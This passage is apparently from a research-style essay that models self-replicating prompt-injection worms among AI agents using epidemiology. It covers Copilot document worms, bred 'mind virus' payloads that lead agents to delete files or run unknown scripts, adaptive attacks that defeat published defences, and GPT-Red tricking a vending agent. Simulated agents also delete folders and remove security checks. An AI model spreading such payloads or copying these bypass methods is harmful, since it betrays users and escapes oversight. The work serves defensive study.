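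Måløy argues that the weakness is hard to remove because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text may already have influenced the judgement. A second model added as a guard has the same weakness, and it must be about as capable as the first to recognise a sophisticated attack.

This is a good argument against relying on a model to detect every payload, but a much weaker argument that nothing can work, because some defences don't depend on detection. Zha and Wang's rules, for example, restrict what an agent may do after it reads outside content, whatever that content is. Microsoft could similarly stop Copilot from using any file the user had not chosen. That would work equally well however the payload was worded, but would remove a feature many customers presumably want.

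### After publication

Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix for the worm itself by early December 2026. It may still have made one, since a provider can change its service without telling anyone.

Other attacks on Copilot continued to work in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that on 3 December the security company Cato Networks published three ways a malicious email could make Copilot leak confidential data. None of these attacks was self-replicating. Microsoft's protection against injected instructions failed to stop them, and TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that Copilot refused an instruction in one form but followed it in another. Måløy had found the same limitation in April.

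According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received reports of these three flaws between 29 July and 20 August and patched them between 17 September and 15 November, so each patch took between 28 and 109 days. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Copilot is also becoming a more common way to produce documents. In November Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). If people now draft more of their files with Copilot, m rises, and such a worm could spread with a lower q.

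### Coverage and recognition

A central update can cover nearly every user as soon as the provider switches its servers to the new version. Traditional software patches work more like a vaccination campaign, which takes weeks or months. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, could still spread about a month after a patch was available because each server's owner had to install it. In the comments on a post by the security writer Schneier (2026), a reader makes the same point about WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that struck months after Microsoft had patched the flaw they used. Those worms spread during the delay between a patch's release and its installation, whereas the delay in the Copilot case came earlier, while Microsoft had no fix that worked against the payload then in use.

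Even a provider's fixes do not always reach everyone automatically. Måløy reported two other Copilot flaws in 2026. One allowed a web page to plant an entry in the assistant's memory, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers without any action from them. The other allowed outside emails to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. Microsoft tells customers in its advisory that they can protect themselves by turning on a feature that marks external senders, which lets its safeguards isolate the untrusted text. A company whose administrator never turns it on remains exposed, much like the owner of an unpatched server in 2001.

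A vaccine needs high efficacy as well as high coverage, and 95% efficacy has a different effect for a vaccine than for a software filter. Suppose that R0 is 4 and everyone receives a vaccine that protects each person independently with probability 0.95. The reproduction number falls to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and every outbreak dies out. If every agent instead receives a filter that detects 95% of payloads, those payloads cannot spread, but the other 5% still have a reproduction number of 4.

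The average R is 0.2 in both cases, but an attacker can keep rewording the payload, or automate the search, until one version is among the 5%.

A provider therefore needs to know how long someone trying to bypass an update takes to succeed. For Copilot, it took less than a week in April and about a day in July. The provider learns little from the fact that an update reached every user and stopped every known payload.

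### The race between spread and response

If the number of infected agents doubles every d hours, an outbreak that starts with N₀ agents has grown after t hours to

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose that it starts with one agent and doubles every hour. After 8 hours it has reached 2⁸ = 256 agents, and it would pass 10,000 after 13.3 hours. In a population of exactly 10,000 the growth slows as uninfected agents run out. If agents mix at random and do not recover, the infected number follows the logistic curve

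N(t) = 10,000 × 2ᵗ / (9,999 + 2ᵗ).

The table shows how many agents are infected when a central update stops all further transmission.

| Hours until the update | With unlimited doubling | In a population of 10,000 | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 9% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 29% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 45% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 62% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 87% |

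Delaying the update by an hour adds the most infections in the middle of the outbreak. A delay from hour 7 to hour 8 adds about 120, while a delay from hour 12 to hour 13 adds about 1,600. By hour 16, even a perfect update arrives too late to protect most agents.

The provider can start on an update only after somebody notices the worm. Suppose that nobody does until 100 agents are infected, which takes 6.6 hours, and that the update then takes another 8 hours. About 72% of the population is infected by the time it arrives, compared with 2.5% if the provider had known from the start. Noticing the outbreak sooner can therefore help as much as writing the fix faster.

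Microsoft took 25 days to confirm Måløy's report. A worm that doubled every hour would go from one agent to 30 million in about 25 hours if nothing slowed it. The Word worm would spread much more slowly because it depends on people writing documents. Starting from one infected document, weekly doubling would have produced about 12 after 25 days and 1.6 million after 144 days. Daily doubling would have produced more than 30 million by the day Microsoft confirmed the problem. The doubling time in a real company is unknown, and it affects these results far more than a few days' delay in the response.

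Microsoft would probably also respond faster to a live outbreak than to a private report of a flaw. It could turn off the affected feature for everyone while it looked for a better fix, and to do so it would only need to know how the payload gets in. Health authorities can seldom intervene so completely.

The calculation favours the defender more when the attacker rewords the payload during the outbreak. An update stops every copy of the old wording, so the new wording has to start again from wherever the attacker releases it. If each version starts with one agent, doubles hourly and is stopped by an update after 8 hours, ten versions infect about 2,560 agents in total, or fewer if some agents catch more than one. Without updates, the first version alone would pass that number in less than 12 hours. Fast central updates can therefore turn exponential growth into roughly linear growth, where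 the damage depends on how many versions the attacker writes.

This holds only if the attacker has to start small. A version released to 40 agents at once would reach 10,240 in the same 8 hours by doubling every hour. The attacker might also be able to change the wording in agents that are already infected. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an outside service supplied the payload's text for each new file, and whoever controls such a service could replace the text everywhere before the update arrived. The new version would then start in every agent already infected.

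### What an update leaves behind

Updating Copilot changes how it responds to a payload but does not remove the payload from any file. Every infected document remains a reservoir, and the halved figures in it remain wrong. Someone may copy those figures into a budget by hand, so the errors can keep spreading after the infection has stopped.

These reservoirs are harder to clear than the ones in AgentWorm. A marketplace can withdraw one malicious skill, but documents exist in many copies, some on private computers or with other companies. A provider could search its own storage for known payloads, but it would miss copies stored elsewhere and any wording it did not recognise. Måløy suggests that generated documents carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. This would let an organisation find the documents that descend from an infected one, though it would not prevent infection.

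An assistant's memory can hold instructions in the same way. The entry that Måløy planted through a web page followed the user from session to session until somebody deleted it by hand. Companies already use this technique to promote themselves. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in 14 industries, behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. When a user clicks one of these buttons, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These prompts don't replicate, but blocking new ones doesn't remove the old entries, which continue to influence the assistant's answers.

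A central update also misses some agents. Operators who run an open model on their own computers must install each new version themselves, as server operators had to install the patch against Code Red. Other operators use a provider's service but pin their agents to one version of a model, because they have tested it and don't want its behaviour to change. Pinning also preserves that version's weaknesses. Whether the agents left out can sustain an outbreak depends on how many contacts they have with one another. Even if they can't, they can still produce infected documents, and some of these will reach updated agents.

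### When an upgrade removes protection

An update that reaches every user at once can expose them all as well as protect them. If a provider replaces a model that resists a certain payload with one that follows it, all the agents become susceptible on the same day. In contrast, a population's protection against a disease usually declines gradually, because people lose immunity at different times.

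New models usually resist injections better on average, but Lee and Tiwari's results for GPT-4o showed that they can still be vulnerable to payloads their predecessors resisted. An upgrade can therefore make an outbreak possible, since an outbreak needs only one payload that works.

Reservoirs make this worse. Suppose stored files hold 100 different payloads that the current model ignores, and each has an independent 1% chance of working on the next model. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That payload could start spreading from many agents, because every file that holds it could infect an agent as soon as somebody uses the file. If 256 agents became infected at once and the number then doubled hourly, it would pass 10,000 in 5.3 hours, compared with 13.3 hours from a single agent, so the provider would have eight fewer hours to respond.

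A provider can limit this risk by giving the new model to a small group of users first, but the absence of an outbreak in that group is little evidence that a full release would be safe. In the example network of 10,000 agents, a payload with T = 0.5 on the new model would have R = 17.7 if every agent ran that model. If a randomly chosen 1% of agents receive it, R is only about 0.18, and any outbreak dies out because nearly all of the trial group's contacts still run the old model, which resists the payload. Once more than 5.6% of agents have upgraded, R passes 1 and the same payload can spread.

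Deliberate tests would reveal more than waiting for an outbreak in the trial group. The provider can run the new model on every payload it has collected, including those that earlier models had long resisted, and delay the upgrade if any of them works. This covers the known payloads in the reservoirs but gives little assurance against those that nobody has reported. The provider can release a new filter to everyone immediately if it only blocks more than its predecessor, because such a filter adds no new susceptibility and can at worst interrupt legitimate work. A new model, however, can fail in ways that the old one did not, so the speed of a central update, which is valuable during an outbreak, is a risk when there is no outbreak to stop.

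## The mind virus experiments: payloads that change as they spread

Måløy reworded his payload on purpose, but a payload can also change without an attacker's help, because language models often paraphrase or shorten what they pass on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey tested whether payloads survive such changes and whether the changes can make them more infectious, as mutations sometimes do for a virus. All four were Anthropic employees or research fellows.

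In the mind virus experiments, a mind virus is an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. It spreads by persuasion in ordinary messages, not by hidden text or automatic copying. Some payloads promoted an ideology, and others made the agent take a particular action.

### Breeding a payload

The researchers could not predict which wordings would spread, so they used repeated rounds of testing and selection to find them. A language model wrote a first set of payloads, and the researchers scored how well each one spread among a few simulated agents. The model then wrote new versions of the most successful ones. After about 9 to 14 such rounds, the researchers tested the best payloads more thoroughly.

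This process is closer to dog breeding than to the natural evolution of a virus. A model wrote the variants as intended improvements, a computer copied them perfectly, and the researchers' score determined which ones survived.

The researchers bred the payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two fast models that were relatively easy to infect. Results on other models therefore partly measure how well the payloads transfer.

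### A team of six coding agents

In the first experiment, six agents worked through a list of programming tasks. The researchers infected one through its standing instructions and allowed it only to message the others. After 30 turns, a language model scored each agent's private memory file from 0 to 3 for adoption of the ideology, and only a score of 3 counted as an infection.

Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for AI welfare, were mostly benign. The others favoured the dominance of one country or of AI systems over people. The AI-dominance payload infected agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but none running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign payloads spread on all these models, except that the test could not count DeepSeek agents as infected in the AI-welfare runs because they did not write to their memory files.

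Far fewer agents became infected when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who had to pass the payload to the rest. So the first agent probably caused most of the infections in the ordinary runs directly. Those runs show that one agent can persuade its teammates, but they provide little evidence of whether the teammates would infect enough others to sustain an outbreak.

### A chain of agents whose conversations are wiped

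The second experiment measured repeated transmission. An infected agent and a clean one could exchange messages over ten turns each, and then the researchers wiped the conversation. The payload survived only if the newly infected agent had saved it in a file. That agent then exchanged messages with other clean agents.

One of the files was an identity file, which describes the agent's character and goals. Like the file that AgentWorm infected, it is part of the model's instructions in every session, and the agent can edit it.

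Simulating every infection would soon have required too much computation, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected in the previous hop. If a share p of meetings leads to infection and each infected agent meets m clean agents, then R = mp, and the infection can grow if m is greater than 1/p.

A payload can last for many hops in this experiment and still be unable to cause an epidemic. Suppose each meeting has a probability p = 0.2 of passing on the payload, and there are 20 meetings per hop. The chance that at least one meeting in a hop succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so the payload has about a 79% chance of lasting 20 hops. But if agents in a real population met only three others each, R would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the outbreak would die out.

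The researchers bred four action payloads, which made agents advertise a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly mark a user's code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. Infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. AgentWorm's direct messages had weakened with rewriting, but these payloads contained an instruction to copy them exactly, and most agents followed it.

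How well an infected agent spread the payload depended heavily on where it had saved it.

| Where the payload was saved | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Sender failed to pass it on | Recipient resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference in spread between payloads in identity files and payloads in other files comes from the sender. Agents often overlooked or dismissed a payload in an ordinary file when they woke up, because it was not among their instructions. When the sender did pass the payload on, the recipient became infected 71% of the time if the payload came from an identity file and about 55% of the time if it came from another file.

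The overall infection rate is about 50%, so an infected agent has to meet more than two clean agents for the outbreak to grow. An agent with the payload in an ordinary file would have to meet about six to infect one on average. Making identity files read-only, as Zha and Wang's rules would, should therefore slow the spread considerably. The exact benefit is uncertain because the agents chose where to save the payload, and those that kept it out of their identity files may already have been less persuaded by it.

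### Resistance by model and by harmfulness

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers put a payload directly into a Sonnet agent's identity file, the agent removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI-dominance payload in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one kind of payload therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

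General capability did not reliably predict susceptibility either. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested six other models as coding agents that write reusable tools for themselves. When a few stored tools contained planted malicious text, the agents copied it into new tools on 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model. Here too, neither model size nor overall capability explained these differences. On a second set of tasks, the most susceptible model's rate fell from 42% to 25%, while the least susceptible model's rose from 20% to 31%.

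Harmful ideologies generally spread less well than benign ones. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in the chain, and attempts to breed one for that model failed. But the payload that deleted a user's files did spread among Haiku agents, because it presented the deletion as useful housekeeping. An agent can refuse a payload as harmful only if it recognises the harm, so a harmful action with an innocent explanation may spread as well as a harmless one.

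Agents with an empty identity file and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Programming tasks reduced the spread mainly by distracting infected agents, which then did not pass the payload on. Agents were more suspicious when their instructions described the conversation as part of a social network.

### Twenty hops and the conditions for selection

The researchers looked for natural selection by running each action payload through a chain of 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop. All four payloads reached the end of the chain. The file-deleting and code-marking payloads sometimes changed, but the changed copies usually died out. The advertising and installation payloads accumulated changes, and by the last hop some copies of the advertising payload shared little wording with the original.

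The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some versions of the advertising and installation payloads infected more agents than the originals. A few now included a record of the agents that had accepted them before, and others had softer commands.

Selection can improve a payload in this way if copies vary, later copies inherit the variations, and some variations spread better than others.

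The payloads included instructions to copy them exactly, but some agents rewrote them. These changes were probably not random in the way most genetic mutations are, since a language model may remove a passage it would refuse to pass on.

The researchers contributed much more to inheritance. Their breeding had favoured payloads with instructions to copy them exactly, and they gave every agent an identity file it could rewrite. In the 20-hop runs they also deleted all other files between hops, so the payload could survive only in the identity file. Inheritance is less reliable without such help. When the agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to carry a payload in memory and write it out again, they summarised it or left parts out. The payload deteriorated with every hop, and selection cannot build on improvements that are lost in copying.

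The researchers supplied the 20 meetings and an endless stream of clean agents, but differences in spread came from the agents' responses. A modest advantage can matter within 20 hops. If a new version infects 60% of the agents it meets and the original infects 50%, the ratio of new copies to old grows by a factor of 1.2 per hop. At that rate, a version that starts in one infected agent in ten will be in half of the infected agents after about 12 hops.

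Luck can have the same effect in such a small population. If half of the 20 meetings succeed, about ten agents are infected at each hop, and a change that doesn't affect infectiousness has about a one-in-ten chance of eventually appearing in every copy. A version's survival to hop 20 is therefore weak evidence that it spreads better.

The separate test in 50 meetings is stronger evidence, but still imprecise. With infection rates near 50%, the measured rates of two equally infectious versions can easily differ by up to 20 percentage points by chance. The best of several versions will also tend to look better than it is. The experiment gives good reason to think payloads can improve by selection, but it would take a larger repeat to tell how much or how often.

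Selection also does not preserve the attacker's goal. In chains of up to ten hops with ideological payloads, the infection rate often held steady while the ideology faded. One payload began by promoting American dominance and became a message about the agents' dependence on their hardware and operating system. The agents had kept the part that made them pass the message on and replaced the rest with content they were less likely to reject. An attacker who wants a particular harm therefore has to prevent most changes, including some that would help the payload spread.

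### A paragraph of warning

The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of the identity file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The researchers wrote it without tuning, and it completely stopped the action payloads from spreading. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the payload from their files, so protection could spread too, as it did in *Cowpox*.

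The warning works somewhat like a vaccine against a part of a virus that cannot change without making the virus less infectious. It targets the payload's instruction to spread. An attacker can change the payload's story or the action it demands, but in these experiments payloads without a clear instruction to spread soon died out. Microsoft's first fix for Copilot, in contrast, stopped the original payload but not a reworded version.

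If an infected agent meets ten others and infects half of those without the warning paragraph, R is 5 when no agents have the warning, so herd immunity would require giving it to 80% of agents at random. A provider could add the paragraph to every agent at once, but a payload that got past it could then spread widely.

The researchers tried to breed such a payload by running their search for 15 generations against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. They tested more than 150 variants, but none spread beyond one hop. The best variant of the advertising payload infected the next agent about 5% of the time. In rare cases, an agent carried out the action but refused to pass on the payload. The warning therefore prevented spread more reliably than it prevented harm, the reverse of what blocking commands did in the AgentWorm trials.

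The model that wrote the variants made almost no progress, even though it saw the full conversations in which earlier variants had failed. This is a counterexample to the claim that an attacker who can see how a defence responds will always get past it. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the warning also failed.

However, 150 failures do not rule out rare successes. Even if the variants had been independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 2% of such variants work, and an attacker could try far more than 150. The variants were not independent, because each generation descended from the last, so the search may have mostly tested a few similar ideas.

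The search method had also failed earlier on an easier problem, when it never found a file-deleting payload that spread among Haiku agents that had not been given the warning. A different method, in which the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6 revised one payload at a time, found one. The researchers do not report trying that method on agents given the warning, and a model trained at scale to find attacks might do even better.

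Warnings have also worked less well elsewhere. The strictest one in the AgentWorm trials still let more than a third of attacks succeed. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, likewise found that the effectiveness of defences written into an agent's instructions depended on the model, and that attackers could bypass them on vulnerable models. A warning to the model also cannot stop a payload that other software copies automatically, like the picture in *Agent Smith*. Warnings are easy to add and apparently work very well against persuasive messages on one model, but operators would be unwise to rely on them alone.

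### The search for mind viruses on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where tens of thousands of them interacted at its peak. Papadopoulos and his co-authors searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts, dating up to 18 March 2026, for payloads spreading in the wild. They first removed about half the posts, which mentioned a cryptocurrency token that had been the subject of a spam campaign. A keyword search reduced the rest to about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

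The researchers then looked for other posts that shared the same links, unusual names, long strings of words or general meaning. In nearly every group of matching posts, one account or a handful had written most of them. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation. Seven coordinated accounts, probably run by one person, produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instructions, but new posts ended soon after those seven accounts stopped posting.

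The one partial exception was a mock religion, which stayed active for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's identity file, but other agents made fewer than ten posts containing it. Human interest in the religion may explain some of the activity.

The search is good evidence that no payload with open instructions to spread caused a large outbreak in Moltbook's public posts during that period, because such an outbreak would have left similar posts by many unrelated agents. It is weaker evidence that no payload ever made a second hop. If R were 0.5, activity would stop soon after the original accounts stopped, even if some payloads had passed through two or three agents.

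Other kinds of spread would be harder to find. The keyword search could miss a payload with no obvious request to copy it, and later steps covered only posts related to those already flagged. A payload that changed as it spread might differ too much from its earlier versions to be grouped with them. A search of public posts also can't detect spread through private messages, agents' own files, or documents that people exchange, which carried the infection in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

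The researchers' experiments suggest that a mind virus would have had difficulty spreading on Moltbook. They built a local imitation of the site and tried to breed payloads that would spread through posts. Some payloads infected the first agent, but its posts mixed them with the surrounding philosophical discussions, and none infected a second agent. An installation script that directly overwrote the agent's identity file was more successful. It infected Gemini 3 Flash agents about 60% of the time over one hop, but the researchers did not test it over several hops.

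Attackers also need self-replication less on a public network. Anyone can flood Moltbook with automated posts that every agent may read, which is easier than persuading agents to repeat them. A self-replicating payload would be more useful inside a company, where an outsider may be able to reach only one agent, several contacts away from the one with access to valuable data.

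## Influenza and GPT-Red: blind mutation compared with deliberate search

Some mind viruses improved while agents copied them, much as influenza changes while it infects people. An attacker can rewrite a payload without any infected agents. Suppressing an outbreak early gives influenza fewer chances to change, but it may not slow an attacker at all.

### How influenza escapes immunity

Influenza carries its genes as RNA, and the enzyme that copies them makes frequent errors without correcting them. Most errors either harm the virus or have no effect. A few alter haemagglutinin, the surface protein that attaches the virus to a cell and the main target of protective antibodies. If people's antibodies bind poorly to the altered protein, the new variant can infect people who are immune to related strains, so it has more hosts and spreads further. Virologists call this process antigenic drift.

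Drift needs both infections, which produce the variants, and immunity, since escaping antibodies is no advantage in a population that has none.

Laboratories measure drift by taking serum with antibodies against one strain and testing how far they can dilute it before it stops blocking another. Smith and colleagues (2004) turned such measurements into a map of H3N2, one of the two types of influenza A that circulate in people every year. One unit of distance on the map stands for a twofold dilution, so antibodies against one strain are about eight times less effective against a strain three units away. Viruses from 1968 to 2003 formed 11 clusters on the map. The virus jumped from one cluster to the next about once every three or four years.

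The genes changed more smoothly than the map suggests. *Predicting Influenza Antigenicity by Matrix Completion With Antigen and Antiserum Similarity* compares the haemagglutinin of 253 viruses from the same 11 clusters. On average, two viruses from one cluster differed at 0.4% to 2.5% of positions in the protein, and two from different clusters at 2.5% to 16.5%. *Predicting influenza antigenicity from Hemagglutintin sequence data* also found gradual genetic change but sudden antigenic change in 1,638 sequences from 1968 to 2014, although it predicted the antigenic distances from the sequences instead of measuring them. Apparently only a few mutations greatly change how well antibodies recognise the virus, and many have little effect.

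H1N1, the other seasonal type, also changed in jumps, but more slowly. *Computational Identification of Antigenicity-Associated Sites in the Hemagglutinin Protein* reports two large jumps and one small one between 1977 and 2008. A vaccine can therefore work well for several years and then lose much of its effect when a new cluster takes over.

### What an escape costs

A mutation that helps the virus escape antibodies can also harm it. Many antibodies bind close to the site where haemagglutinin attaches to the cell, so a mutation that keeps an antibody from binding may also weaken that attachment. Other mutations make the protein less stable. Biologists call this harm a fitness cost. The variant spreads only if it gains more infections by escaping immunity than it loses through the harm.

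Fitness costs also make some variants very unlikely to evolve. Suppose escape takes two mutations, each arises independently in one infection in 10,000, and either one alone makes the virus much less infectious. Both arise together in only one infection in 100 million. The virus can't easily acquire them one at a time either, because viruses with only one mutation tend to die out before the other appears.

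An attacker can get past this obstacle by saving a failed draft and revising it as many times as necessary, because only the finished payload has to work. Evading a filter can still reduce a payload's fitness, since the wording that gets through may be less persuasive or harder for an agent to copy correctly. The size of this reduction depends on the defence.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

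In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had tested only a fixed collection of known attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence and revised the attacks based on how it responded. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

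Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside content. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on known injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Separate filters did little better, and the most resistant of the four tested still let through 71% of attacks, partly because many successful injections looked harmless out of context. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

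The automated search worked much like the breeding of the mind viruses, and it ran entirely on the researchers' computers before any payload had to spread.

These attackers seem to have given up little to evade defences. When a defence consisted only of extra instructions in the prompt, the same types of attack worked with it as without it. The warning against mind viruses was harder to evade, probably because it targeted the instruction to spread, which the payload needed.

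Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search received the filters' confidence scores after each attempt, which a real service might not reveal. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort it would take. Their results are strong evidence that an adaptive attacker can escape such defences, but a provider cannot use them to predict how soon that will happen.

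More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Together, they succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. If only skilled people could find the best attacks, their number would limit how fast new ones appeared, but that limit may not have lasted long.

### An attacker trained against defenders

*GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. During training, GPT-Red wrote prompt injections while defender models attempted ordinary tasks. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for some of its largest training runs of this kind. It keeps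 GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. Both attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side made, so a difference in attempts may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.1 was also several releases old by July 2026, when OpenAI published the result.

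OpenAI reports that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which it does not name. Direct injection usually means that the person writing to the model supplies the attack, while indirect injection places it in content that the model reads, such as an email. Worms rely on indirect injection, so the sixfold improvement may not apply to them, but OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection.

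GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of success. In Anthropic's test with indirect attacks from the Gray Swan competition, the corresponding chance was 20%. The two tests used different kinds of attack, but the contrast suggests that a model can resist the attacker it trained against much better than it resists others.

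A smaller experiment shows how an attacker can practise in private. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, and a close simulation of that agent. GPT-Red practised its attacks on the simulation, then used what it had learned on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. An outsider would have to build such a simulation first, but the practice caused no activity on the live agent that could have warned its owner.

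### Self-replicating injections before any outbreak

OpenAI also searched for injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June 2026. OpenAI published it on 25 September in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the attacking model had a goal like GPT-Red's and a second goal of making the agent repeat the injection somewhere public.

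The search found injections that agents copied into emails, files and code comments. One agent also deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file, and another removed a security check from a software build script. In the email and file examples, the attacker and the target were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. In an example on the messaging service Slack, both were GPT-5.5. These results don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist such injections.

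All the agents' actions were simulated, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another, so they can't be used to estimate R. But the experiments produced several self-replicating payloads when, as far as OpenAI knew, no agents in the world were infected, whereas a virus needs infected hosts to produce variants.

### Two escape rates

Let I(t) be the number of infected hosts at time t. If each infected host produces a successful escape variant at rate μ, then new variants appear at the rate

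μI(t).

A successful variant here means one that escapes immunity and goes on to spread. Many variants that could spread die out by chance while only a few hosts carry them, which makes μ smaller. An attacker searching offline finds working payloads at a rate λ that does not depend on I(t). If an outbreak lasts for a time D, the expected numbers of escape variants are

μ∫I(t)dt for random mutation and λD for deliberate search,

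where the integral runs over the whole outbreak. It counts host-days of infection, so ten hosts infected for five days each contribute 50. If the expected number is m and escapes occur independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

A hypothetical outbreak shows how differently early suppression affects the two rates. The number of infected hosts starts at one and doubles every day until control measures begin, then halves every day. The population is large enough that uninfected hosts do not run out. Let μ be one variant per 10,000 host-days, and let the attacker find a working payload every 20 days on average, so λ = 0.05 per day.

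| | Control begins on day 8 | Control begins on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number infected | 256 | 4,096 |
| Time until one host is left | 16 days | 24 days |
| Host-days of infection | 736 | 11,816 |
| Chance of escape by random mutation | 7% | 69% |
| Chance of escape by deliberate search | 55% | 70% |

When control begins on day 12, escape by mutation (69%) is about as likely as the attacker finding a new payload (70%). Starting control four days earlier reduces host-days by a factor of 16 and lowers the chance of escape by mutation to 7%. The chance that the attacker finds a new payload falls only to 55%, and that drop is entirely due to the shorter outbreak.

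Even that small gain disappears if the attacker keeps searching after the outbreak ends. The probability that the attacker has found at least one working payload by day 100 is over 99%, regardless of when control began. By then, mutation has stopped because no infected hosts remain.

The same difference matters when R is below 1, the epidemic threshold. An outbreak that starts with one host then infects an average of 1/(1 − R) hosts, including the first, which is ten hosts at R = 0.9 and two at R = 0.5. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a virus about a fifth as many chances to produce an escape variant, but it does not slow an attacker's search.

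Early suppression still limits the damage from each payload, often by a large factor, but it delays the next payload less than it would delay the next variant of a virus.

### What sets the attacker's rate

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts per day and each works with probability q, independently of the others. The expected number of successes per day is then λ = nq. Better defences lower q, while cheaper computing raises n. In OpenAI's test of indirect injection, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time. At 1,000 attempts a day, the first rate would give about 38 successes a day, and the second would give one every two days.

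Neither figure is a good estimate for a worm, because the attacks did not have to copy themselves and repeated attempts are rarely independent. Måløy's two rewordings for Copilot give another estimate, roughly one working payload every four days, though most attackers would probably be slower.

The assumption that λ is constant also has limits, because attackers may give up after a failure or search harder when a successful outbreak shows that there is money to be made. To attack a model that runs only on its provider's servers, they must send at least some attempts to that provider, which can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. They could practise on an open model instead, but in the Gray Swan competition, attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Private search is therefore easiest when the target is itself an open model.

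Payloads can also change while they spread, as the mind viruses did, which adds μI(t) to the attacker's rate, λ, for a combined rate of λ + μI(t). Suppressing an outbreak removes μI(t) but leaves the attacker's rate unchanged.

Deliberate search can also depend on prevalence if the worm does the searching. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a University of Toronto prototype that uses AI to tailor its attack to each computer it reaches. The prototype infected 73.8% of a test network in seven days by exploiting flaws in software, not prompts. If each agent infected by a prompt-borne worm searched for new payloads in the same way at rate ν, the total rate would become λ + (μ + ν)I(t). Early suppression would then slow the search as well as the spread, because fewer infected agents would be searching.

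### The defender can search too

A provider can also look for new payloads before attackers use them. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI has used automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3.

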